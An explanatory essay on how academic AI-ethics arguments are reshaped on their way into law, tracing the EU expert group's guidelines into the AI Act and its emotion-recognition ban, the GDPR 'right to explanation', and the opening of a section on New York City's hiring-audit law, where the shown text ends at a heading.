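# How academic arguments about AI ethics become legislation, and what distorts them on the way

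## How an academic argument reaches a statute

AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and who should answer for the harm when they do it badly. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued, for example, about whether hiring software treats applicants fairly and whether a machine can read feelings from a face. For years most of this work stayed in journals, conference papers and voluntary codes of conduct, but then lawmakers began to draw on it. New York City passed a law on auditing hiring software in 2021. Colorado followed in 2024 with a statute on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system treats legally protected groups unequally or produces unequal results for them. That year the European Union (EU) also adopted the AI Act, a general law on AI systems that applies in all its member states.

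Scholars seldom write the text of such laws. Their research reaches policymakers through knowledge brokers, people or organisations that select, simplify or reframe it on the way. A broker can be a think tank, an advocacy group, a company's lobbyist or a professor on an expert panel. Drafters, committees, negotiators and agencies can then change the words. Some of their changes damage the argument, while others are an ordinary part of democracy, in which legislators should listen to scholars but need not follow them. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of who made each change and when.

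### The route of one argument

In a hypothetical case, a linguist tests software that grades school essays. She finds that it gives pupils who write in a second language lower marks than teachers do, but its marks for native speakers match the teachers'. She argues that this wrongs the pupils when the mark decides something important, such as a college place, and no teacher reads the essay. She proposes that a teacher who has not seen the software's mark also grade the essay.

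When the paper is published, the researcher controls nearly every word. Peer reviewers can ask her to add caveats, but her university's press office can then remove them, because "Software marks down immigrant children" fits in a headline and the part about college places does not.

Next, knowledge brokers pick up the paper. A charity for immigrant families puts the finding in a two-page briefing beside its own demands. The software makers' trade association quotes a remark near the end of the same paper that the newest version of the software did better. Neither group needs the linguist's consent, and a legislator's staff are more likely to read one of the briefings than the paper.

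The briefing becomes a bill when somebody turns it into statutory language. An outside organisation may do this by offering lawmakers a model bill, a ready-made text for them to copy or adapt. Otherwise the legislator's staff and the legislature's professional drafters write it. Unlike a journal article, a law must let a headteacher, and later a judge, tell whom it covers. The scope definition settles this. "A mark that decides something that matters" is too vague, so the drafter writes "an examination worth at least 20 per cent of the final grade". The percentage is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what the lawmakers care about, so it will include some trivial tests and leave out some important ones.

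In an American legislature a member has to introduce the bill, and this sponsor can alter it first to win support from colleagues. In the invented case the sponsor leaves out private schools. A committee then holds a hearing. Witnesses cannot change the text themselves, but the chair usually has a large say in who speaks and in what order, and members tend to amend the parts that they heard complaints about. When the committee votes on amendments, somebody points out that a second marking of every examination costs money. The members replace it with a teacher's review at the parents' request. (The chair could also have killed the bill by never calling a vote.)

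Party leaders, the governor's staff and lobbyists then bargain over what is left of the bill, mostly in private, so an outsider who compares two versions can see what changed but often not who wanted the change. By the final vote, most legislators can only accept or reject the bill.

A statute's meaning can still change after it is enacted. Many statutes leave the detail to rulemaking, in which an agency publishes draft rules, takes public comments and then issues binding rules. Here the agency has to decide what counts as a "review". If it lets the teacher see the software's mark first, it removes the feature that made the linguist's remedy work, and no legislator has voted on that change. During enforcement, the last stage, officials choose which breaches to pursue and courts decide what the words mean. Parents who never learn that a machine marked the essay are unlikely to use their right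 to ask for a review.

The stages are listed in order for convenience. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that John Kingdon, the political scientist whose account of agenda-setting they discuss, rejected the idea that the process is linear. A bill may fail and be reintroduced, skip hearings, or gain its scholarly justification after it is drafted. The stages are still useful for knowing where to look for the person who made a change.

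### A US state, the US Congress and the European Union

The same argument would pass through different hands in different places.

| | US state | US Congress | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who introduces the text | A member of the legislature | A member of the House or the Senate | The European Commission, the EU's executive, in nearly all cases |
| Who amends it | Committees, then each chamber (Nebraska has only one) | Committees, then each chamber | The elected Parliament, and the Council, where national governments sit |
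| How two versions become one | One chamber accepts the other's text, or a joint committee writes a compromise | The same, or party leaders settle a text and fold it into a larger bill | Negotiators for Parliament and Council meet, with the Commission present, in a "trilogue" |
| Who can stop it at the end | The governor, by veto | The president, by veto; in the Senate, 41 of 100 members can block most bills | Parliament, or enough governments in the Council |
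| Who fills in the detail | A state agency or the attorney general, where the statute gives the power | A federal agency | The Commission, and the standards bodies to which it turns for technical rules |
| Who enforces | The attorney general, an agency, sometimes private plaintiffs | Federal agencies, sometimes private plaintiffs | Mostly national authorities; the Commission for some rules |

In many states the legislature sits for only a few months a year and members have small staffs, so a finished draft from outside is attractive. A bill can go from introduction to signature in one spring. Governors in a few states can send a bill back with proposed amendments, and in New York they often sign on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes the following session. A law that a scholar praised when it was signed may therefore be worded differently a year later.

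Members of Congress introduce many thousands of bills in each two-year term, and a few hundred become law. Much of what passes is part of a larger bill, such as the annual defence bill, where a short provision may get little debate of its own. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a court may decide what a vague phrase means instead of the agency's experts.

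The European Commission writes the first draft of EU laws, so a scholar or broker who wants to shape the text has the most to gain before the proposal appears, through expert groups and public consultations. EU laws also open with recitals, paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but create no obligation by themselves. Negotiators who cannot agree to put an argument into the binding articles can leave it in a recital, where its supporters can still point to it. A regulation, like the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each national parliament to write its own version, so up to 27 more legislatures can change how the argument is expressed in law.

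### Why some arguments get through

Social scientists have been asking since the 1970s why officials take up some research and ignore the rest. In *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization* (1979), Nathan Caplan argued that researchers and policymakers live in separate worlds, with different and often conflicting values, different rewards and different languages. In *To bridge the divide between evidence and policy* (2016), Cairney, Oliver and Wellstead reviewed studies from health and environmental science and found that scientists still named jargon, slow research and weak incentives as the obstacles. The usual remedy is a knowledge broker who works between the two groups, though the 2016 paper describes the evidence that brokers help as mixed. Caplan's theory also doesn't easily account for brokers with aims of their own, such as the charity and the trade association in the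 linguist's case.

Carol Weiss, who spent years studying how the US government used social research, thought the complainers defined use too narrowly. Her 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, as summarised on AcaWiki, describes seven kinds of use. Basic research may lead to application, as people imagine it does in physics. Officials may look for a study that solves a problem they have already defined. Researchers may be one voice among many in a common search for an answer. Partisans may use a finding to support a position they already hold, which Weiss called the political model. An agency may use a study tactically, for instance to deflect criticism. Research may also be part of the intellectual life of its time, as subject to fashion as the policy it meets. Weiss thought most social research has its influence through the seventh model, "enlightenment", in which concepts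 and perspectives spread through an informed public until they shape how people see an issue. In an earlier article, which Conaway quotes, she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

Weiss warned that enlightenment spreads bad generalisations as easily as good ones, and that sensational work crowds out careful work. An idea that reaches legislators as a general impression has also usually lost its qualifications, because nobody involved remembers the paper. This matters a good deal for ethical arguments. A legislator may know that "grading software is biased" without knowing that the linguist's complaint was about using it on essays no teacher reads.

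Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains the timing of policy change through three streams that run more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, policy ideas that specialists develop, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. Change becomes possible when the streams meet in a brief "policy window". DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, explain that the streams are joined largely by "policy entrepreneurs", people who put time, energy and resources into showing that their preferred solution fits the problem of the day. A crisis can open the window, but Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that an event as small as a judge's appointment can also set the politics stream moving.

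One source of distortion is that the remedy may be older than the problem. Kingdon compared the community of specialists to the "primeval soup" of early biology. In the passage reprinted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, people float proposals, amend them after criticism and float them again, often for years, and new proposals mostly recombine what already exists. Kingdon borrowed from an earlier theory of organisations in which there are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". If a disclosure rule has been circulating for a decade when the linguist's paper makes the news, the two may well end up in the same bill, whatever she recommended. DeLeo and colleagues, who counted 334 articles that applied Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, repeat an earlier review's finding that its users share a vocabulary but not always the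 definitions. The framework is better at explaining a bill's timing afterwards than at predicting it.

Some experts reach policymakers as a group. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue on international policy coordination, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share principles that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. Governments facing technical uncertainty turn to such a network, and if its members gain posts inside ministries and secretariats, their views become part of the institution. The issue's case studies included whaling, nuclear arms control and the ozone layer. But Haas also reported a study of the economists behind the postwar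 Anglo-American settlement, which found that experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the idea had hardly developed and that most researchers had applied it narrowly, to groups of scientists. AI ethics fits the definition poorly because its scholars disagree about which harm to address first. A legislator who consults them is likely to meet several communities with different causal beliefs and different proposals for legislation.

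Roger Pielke's 2007 book *The Honest Broker* discusses what an expert should do when a legislator asks for advice. In the first chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, Pielke imagines a visitor who asks a local where to eat dinner. A "pure scientist" hands over the government's dietary guidelines and leaves. A "science arbiter" answers the visitor's factual questions, an "issue advocate" presses for one restaurant, and an "honest broker of policy alternatives" sets out what is available and lets the visitor choose. In his online *SERIES* on the framework, Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy and says that committees do the honest broker's job better than individuals. He criticizes the "stealth issue advocate", who presses for one outcome while claiming only to report the science. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later chapter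 of the book, warns that advocacy often takes this form. The name "honest broker" can cause confusion here, since most knowledge brokers in AI policy are openly advocates who select from the research because they want a particular law.

Evidence-based policy is the view that public decisions should rest on the best available research. In AI debates, people often use the phrase to demand proof of harm before any regulation. Justin Parkhurst (2017), in *The politics of evidence*, says that supporters and critics of evidence-based policy worry about two different kinds of bias. Technical bias is a breach of scientific good practice, such as cherry-picking studies or misreporting one. Issue bias occurs when an appeal to evidence shifts the debate, without anyone saying so, toward some questions and away from others. His example is the American Medical Association's call for "evidence-based" abortion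 law that improves women's health. Even if the health research is impeccable, most of the American dispute is about rights, so counting only health evidence already favours one side. Issue bias gives an advantage to things that people have measured or can easily measure. In the linguist's case, a hearing on "the evidence" may cover the gap in marks, which is measurable, and never get to the unmeasurable question of whether a machine should judge a child's writing at all.

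Paul Cairney's work explains why better research does not cure any of this. In *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policy Making*, Cairney (2016) says that policymakers cannot consider everything, so they rely on two shortcuts. They gather enough information from sources they trust, and they go by emotion, belief and habit. More studies reduce uncertainty, which is a lack of information, but do little about ambiguity, which exists when people understand the same problem in different ways. For example, Cairney and colleagues say that tobacco controls become more likely once officials see smoking mainly as an epidemic and no longer as an economic good. They therefore advise scientists to form coalitions, learn where decisions are really made, and tell simple stories that appeal to what policymakers already believe. This is probably sound advice about influence, but the first thing a simple story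 leaves out is the conditions of an argument. Cairney and colleagues insist that researchers must stay explicit about uncertainty, and Cairney and Oliver (2017), in *Evidence-based policymaking is not like evidence-based medicine*, say that how far to go in persuading is a political and value-driven choice.

### Distortion and compromise

An argument is distorted on its way into law when it loses a premise, condition or remedy on which it depends. A democratic compromise may drop the same things, but in a compromise the people with authority to decide openly weigh the argument against other aims, such as cost, liberty or the wishes of voters. Parkhurst's conditions for a legitimate use of evidence are similar, in that representatives of the public make the final decision and deliberate where the public can see them. A committee that votes down a second marking because the state cannot pay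 for it has not distorted the argument for it. The linguist may think the members are stingy, and she may be right, but they heard her argument and gave priority to the budget.

Parkhurst's two biases cover part of the ground. If a committee's summary tells members that all grading software marks down second-language pupils, when the linguist tested one product, that is technical bias. If the chair admits only testimony about marks, that is issue bias. But his terms are for evidence, and an ethical argument has moral premises as well. A lawmaker can report every number correctly and still drop the reason why the numbers mattered. So the comparison has to begin with the argument as its author made it, and three questions take it apart:

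1. What did the argument claim?
2. On what conditions did it rest?
3. What remedy did it call for?

Reduced to two lines, the invented case might end like this:

Suppose a paper argues that grading software marks down pupils who write in a second language, so a teacher should mark the essay without seeing the software's mark whenever that mark alone would decide a college place. The resulting law might only require schools that use grading software to tell parents that they use it.

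The academic claim was about unequal marks, and the proposed remedy was a second mark. The law contains nothing about marks. It provides for a letter to parents, which would suit a different claim, that schools use the software in secret. The argument also depended on the decision being high-stakes and on there being no human reader. The law omits both conditions, so it covers a weekly spelling exercise as fully as a college entrance examination.

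Three answers of this sort establish that the argument changed on the way, but whether the change was a distortion depends on the record. If the committee's report says that teachers' time is scarce, that the members considered a second marking and rejected it, and that they want parents to have at least the information, the change is a fairly candid compromise. If instead the bill's opening findings cite the linguist's paper, but the duty to re-mark disappears between two drafts and nobody gives a reason, the change is a distortion, because the law has the authority of her research but leaves out the part that would have helped the pupils.

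The record is often thin, particularly for negotiations, and sometimes nobody outside the room can tell whether an argument was weighed against other concerns or distorted. Distortion can also happen in public. A sponsor who tells a full chamber that the letter to parents will end unfair marks has distorted the linguist's argument without weighing it against anything.

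## Europe's ethics guidelines, the AI Act and the ban on emotion recognition

In June 2018, almost three years before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). It wanted voluntary ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and separate recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The 52 members came from 28 countries and included ethicists, lawyers, engineers, company managers, trade unionists and consumer advocates. They had nine months to write the guidelines. Their rules called for consensus, with a vote only if that failed, and any member could attach a dissenting opinion.

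In *No red lines*, an article published in English by the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta judged from the same list of members that the group was an industry committee. Of the 52 members, 23 worked for companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and three more came from lobbying associations, which gave industry half the seats. Four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, herself a member, pointed out that the group had no academic specialist in data protection.

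The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and delivered the final text in April 2019. The text centred on "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group derived four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It then used these principles to derive seven requirements for every AI system, down from ten in the draft. The requirements were broad. In the European Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), for example, well-being covers future generations and other living beings, and transparency means that people know they are dealing with a machine and get an explanation suited to them.

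### The red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four ethicists. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that pass for human. Industry members then pressed to remove the term, according to Metzinger, and the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" disappeared from the document. Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, as a leading objector. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on that. In slides for an event at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines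 "strongly industry-dominated".

The published drafts partly support his account. In the version that the AI HLEG released in December 2018, the section on dangerous uses already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", and in a note under it the group publicly acknowledged that its members could not agree how far the listed uses raised concerns. So the softening had begun before the public consultation, when outsiders could not see who wanted what.

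Smuha's defence is that the consensus rule stopped any one group from imposing its views, that nobody used the right to dissent, and that on the most controversial points members often did not divide by profession or employer. But her examples of such points are artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence, and she does not mention the red lines. The journalists' account agrees with hers on artificial general intelligence, since the two members who reportedly threatened to resign over a passage on long-term risks, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, were both academics. Although consensus prevents half the members from dictating a text, it also lets them hold out against a strong one.

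Smuha also points to a sentence for developers that remained in the guidelines: where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides. The clause is not equivalent to a red line, though, because a red line specifies the forbidden practice in advance, whereas the clause leaves developers to decide whether a particular project has an acceptable trade-off.

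Metzinger then accused companies of "ethics washing", or prolonging a debate about ethics to delay legislation. The mathematician Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not adopt, was also disappointed (*The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). In a newspaper article extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines both a compromise of which he is "not proud" and the best document in the world on the subject. Bonefeld-Dahl, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), praised the group's diversity and its plan to test its checklist in real organisations before finalising it.

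Smuha answered the charge of ethics washing by noting that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and had never promised to hold back legislation. Events mostly proved her right. The group's second document, published in June 2019, called for binding rules. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, lists among the proposals "Define red lines" and an end to unjustified biometric tracking and profiling. But Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose European policy manager sat in the group, said the recommendations fell short of what human rights required. In February 2020 the Commission set out its plans for legislation in a White Paper. Two of the group's ethicists then complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen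 to its own experts.

The AI Act of 2024 treats Metzinger's four examples very differently. It bans social scoring. It also bans real-time facial identification by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing attacks. It addresses covert AI by requiring companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It does not cover military systems. Elected legislators made these decisions, which gives the Act an authority that neither Metzinger nor the industry members had.

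### Seven requirements as product-safety law

The group's requirements applied to every AI system. The Act turns them into duties mainly for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, school assessment, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. (Separate rules cover general-purpose models.)

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Nearest duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act | What the duty leaves out |
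|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system (Article 14) | A say for the people whom the system judges |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality rules for training and test data (Article 10) | Privacy, which remains with data-protection law |
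| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions for the organisation using the system (Articles 11 to 13) | An explanation for everyone affected; Article 86 gives one on request for some decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | A search for bias in the data (Article 10) | Equal results, and the involvement of affected groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None; voluntary codes (Article 95) | Nearly everything |
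| Accountability | Quality management (Article 17) and a conformity assessment (Article 43) | Most of the redress that the guidelines wanted for injured people |

The Commission borrowed the structure of the Act from EU rules on products such as toys and machinery, which place duties on the manufacturer. A company that wants to sell a high-risk system must list the risks, reduce them, write the documentation and assess whether the system conforms. For most of the listed uses, it may do the assessment itself. If it follows technical standards that the EU's standards bodies have written and the Commission has accepted, the law presumes that it has met the duties those standards cover. The company then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on household products such as kettles.

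For a philosopher, whether a system treats someone fairly may depend on who uses it, for what purpose, and what the person affected can do about a mistake. But a manufacturer has to settle the question before the first sale, and can only do so for things it controls, such as the data. Fairness therefore becomes a property of a data set, which is a proxy for fair treatment. With the hypothetical essay-grading software from the previous section, the supplier would have to look for bias against second-language pupils and the school would have to appoint someone to oversee the system, but neither would have to give the pupils a second, independent mark.

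The conversion makes sense because inspectors can check whether documentation exists, but nobody can fine a company for insufficient respect for human autonomy. The change in addressee also came partly from the experts, whose 2019 recommendations asked the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before a system's release.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) object in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Commission equated a trustworthy system with one whose risks are acceptable. They found that the White Paper did not use the word "acceptable" as a measure of risk, though it was already prominent in the expert group's guidelines. The word appeared throughout the scheme in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned unacceptable risks and required manufacturers of high-risk systems to reduce any remaining risk to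 an acceptable level.

Whether a risk is acceptable is a moral judgment, and the proposal left most of that judgment to developers, who want to sell the product. Citizens may see the same risk differently, and the proposal gave people affected by a decision no defined role. Laux and colleagues add that institutions earn trustworthiness over time through controls, communication and accountability, so a certificate issued before the system enters the market cannot establish it. They also note that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk are correlated in surveys, but researchers can't say which causes which, so a label may not make people trust AI.

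Legislators addressed part of this criticism before adopting the Act. The final version lets people complain to an authority, gives them a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and requires public bodies to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. The proposal had also required manufacturers to keep monitoring systems after sale, so it was not quite the one-off test that Laux and colleagues describe. But under Article 9 the manufacturer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One part of the expert group's argument was also lost. Metzinger had called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" on the grounds that only people can deserve trust, and Smuha replied that the group meant the people and organisations around the system as well as the machine. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the Act as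 a system in which risk categories and certification stand in for trustworthiness. The CE mark goes on the product, so Metzinger's objection applies to it in a way that it did not apply to the guidelines.

### Reading emotions from faces

The ban on emotion recognition began with a review of psychological research. Emotion recognition software labels a video of a face or a recording of a voice with an emotion such as "angry". Companies have sold it for job interviews, classrooms, call centres and advertising research. The EU itself paid for iBorderCtrl, a project that tested automated lie detection for travellers at its borders.

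Most of these products assume that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who initially held differing views, tested that assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of more than a thousand studies. For each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), they asked whether people who feel it usually make the expected face, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations.

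Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but Barrett told *The Verge* that on average they do so less than 30 per cent of the time. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. The evidence linking expressions to emotions was weaker still in small, remote societies. Much of the research supporting the common view that faces reveal emotions asked volunteers to match posed photographs with emotion words, which measures whether people interpret faces the same way but provides little evidence about feelings. Barrett and her colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer what a person feels from facial movements alone, however good the software, and that using such technology to reach conclusions about people's feelings was premature.

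The 2019 review's argument concerned faces without context, so it left open the possibility that a system with much more information about a person might do better. In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Alan Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to six million online videos and found that 16 types of facial expression appear in similar situations across much of the world. Barrett replied that an association between faces and situations does not show what anyone in the videos felt. The 2019 review called for better research and more caution from companies and their customers, but did not propose a law.

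Advocates turned the review's findings into a call for a ban. In December 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, drew on the review when it urged regulators to prohibit emotion recognition in important decisions about people's lives. In 2022 Access Now, European Digital Rights and other groups asked EU legislators for a full prohibition. They cited the scientific doubts, but also argued that such monitoring would violate human rights even if it worked. That moral argument does not depend on the psychology, and better software would only strengthen it. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, in which national privacy authorities sit, and the EU's own data protection supervisor had already called emotion recognition highly undesirable. They wanted it prohibited with narrow exceptions, such as medical use, but their short passage on the subject did not discuss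 the psychology.

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed classing police and border uses of emotion recognition as high-risk and requiring other users only to tell people that the software was in operation. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education, and added a recital explaining the scientific problem with it. That December, negotiators for Parliament and the national governments settled the final text, which dropped policing and border control from the ban.

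Article 5 of the Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, and lists their shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These are three of the tests that Barrett and her colleagues applied, in the same order. Academic vocabulary can rarely be traced so closely into a statute.

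### Why the ban covers only two places

If software cannot tell anger from a stomach ache in an office, it cannot do so in a shop or a police station either. The decision to ban it only in certain settings must therefore rest on some premise other than the scientific argument.

After raising doubts about the science, Recital 44 cites the "imbalance of power" at work and in education, where people can hardly refuse emotion recognition and may lose a job or a place because of an error. That is a coherent reason to begin the ban there. It also fits the Commission's guidance of February 2025, under which a call centre may not track the emotions of its staff but may track those of its customers, who can hang up.

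But an imbalance of power doesn't explain why the final ban left out the police and border authorities, since hardly anyone has less power than an asylum seeker being interviewed by a border guard. The likeliest explanation is that national governments resisted restrictions on policing generally during the negotiations. Parliament's earlier narrowing of the ban to four areas was a democratic compromise, even if it disappointed the advocates, because Parliament voted in public and put its reasons on the record. The later cut was negotiated behind closed doors, and although the Act keeps the scientific argument in its recital, it gives no reason why that argument should count for less at a border. The later cut is therefore a distortion, because the argument wasn't openly weighed against other aims.

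The exceptions for medical and safety uses are also puzzling, because a system that cannot detect emotions will not detect them better when the purpose is therapy. The usual reply is that medical devices have to pass their own tests of clinical evidence, so an emotion detector for patients would have to be shown to work in another way. This is reasonable for medicine but less convincing for safety, although the Commission has read the safety exception narrowly, to cover threats to life and health but not the protection of property. The Act also excludes fatigue and pain from its definition of emotion, so an employer may still monitor whether a lorry driver is falling asleep.

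Barrett and her colleagues reviewed evidence about faces, but the Act also covers inferences from other biometric data, such as voice and pulse. It does not cover software that looks for anger in the text of an email, because typed words are not biometric data.

Outside work and education, the AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and the loss of the original argument may matter most for these uses. Article 15 requires the supplier to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Suppose volunteers label thousands of photographs "angry" and the supplier's software agrees with them 95 times in 100. The supplier could present that as accuracy and meet its duty under the Act, even though Barrett's review objected that agreement about a face is no evidence of what the person feels.

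### The precedent of the "right to explanation"

The scientific doubt about emotion recognition now appears in a recital, which is not binding. Another academic idea, a right to an explanation of automated decisions, lost legal force in the same way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. In the negotiations, Parliament wanted an article entitling people to an explanation of such a decision, but the final text mentions the explanation only in Recital 71. The binding articles give people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

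Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the law would effectively create a "right to explanation". The phrase spread quickly through computer science, where it helped justify research on interpretable models. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed, because legislators had considered it but put it in a non-binding part of the law. Wachter and her colleagues read the articles as entitling people only to a general description of how a system works, which a company could provide before making any decision about them. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information about a system's logic is not "meaningful" unless it helps a person understand and challenge the decision.

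The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. A claim of trade secrecy would not by itself justify withholding the explanation either, because a court or authority has to weigh that claim against her interest. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome, an approach that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell in 2017.

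Nearly nine years later, Goodman and Flaxman proved broadly right about the right to explanation, and Wachter and her co-authors were right that the recital could not create it alone. The court based the right on the binding words about meaningful information and used the recital to interpret them. Recital 44 of the AI Act could help a judge in the same way, for instance in deciding what counts as a "safety reason". It cannot extend the ban to shops or police stations, because Article 5 has no ambiguous words that could be read that way. Legislators did put a right to explanation of some decisions into an article of the AI Act.

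### Which arguments survive drafting

*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis from Leiden University, offers a general explanation for cases like these. Lake began with 440 position papers that organisations had sent to the Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper, and kept 326 after removing those that were too short or not in English. A program searched each sentence for words and phrases linked to themes such as fundamental rights, innovation, certification or prohibitions, and gave more weight to explicit demands. This produced a profile of what each organisation emphasised, and a clustering algorithm sorted the profiles into six groups. Lake then ran the same program on the White Paper and the final Act and measured which groups' profiles each text resembled.

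The groups cut across the divide between industry and civil society. The largest, concerned with technical governance, mixed companies, universities, public authorities and NGOs. Every group's profile matched the final Act less closely than it had matched the White Paper. The decline was smallest for the technical governance group and largest for the groups that stressed industry's concerns or innovation, although these included some of the richest organisations. The rights-oriented group fell in between. Lake calls this institutional filtering. Demands survive the move into law if drafters can write them as duties, with someone responsible and someone to check compliance, while broad moral or strategic claims shrink, whoever makes them.

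This is plausible, and it fits what happened to the seven requirements rather well, since no inspector would naturally be responsible for societal well-being. But the evidence is thin. Lake acknowledges that similarity cannot show cause. The measure may also have partly produced the result, because "regulation" is one of the words that signal the governance theme and the AI Act refers to itself as "this Regulation" throughout. The thesis reports that about nine per cent of sentences carried a codable belief, but a table in its appendix implies roughly half. Lake also argues that the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which the study did not analyse.

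Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics*, reach a compatible result with a different method. They used eight language models to compare the Act with encyclopedia descriptions of three ethical theories. With every model, the recitals came out closer to all three theories than the binding provisions did. Recitals are explanatory prose, like encyclopedia entries, so style may explain some of the gap.

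The filtering thesis has difficulty explaining the emotion recognition ban. A ban on emotion recognition everywhere would have been at least as easy to draft and enforce as one limited to two locations with two exceptions. Parliament had already drafted a ban on police and border use before the negotiators removed it. Legal form may well explain why the psychology ended up in a recital, but explaining why the ban leaves out other places requires looking at who was bargaining.

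### The delay of the high-risk duties

Legal form also affected when the rules would apply. The prohibitions, including the one on emotion recognition, took effect in February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, with another year for AI in products that already had their own safety rules. But the standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes intended to simplify EU digital law. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, describe the package as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition.

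The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline. The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. It also added a ban on "nudification" apps. Parliament and the governments adopted the delay through the ordinary procedure, so it was a political choice. But the choice was easier because the expert group's requirements had become duties that, unlike a ban, depended on unfinished technical standards. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in 2024, only a few of them from industry, and the panel agreed that the future of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the scope of the law.

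Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties, including the one on accuracy, do not apply to shops or police forces that use emotion recognition. Data-protection law still applies, and the Act also requires them to tell people that the software is in use, except where the law permits police to use it to detect crime.

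## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the companies that make AI systems, but New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is much narrower and puts its duty on employers. An employer who uses hiring software must have an outside auditor calculate, every year, the rates at which the software lets through applicants of different races and sexes, and must publish those rates. No government had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before. The law rests on an old doctrine of American civil rights law and on newer research that applied it to software.

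### Disparate impact

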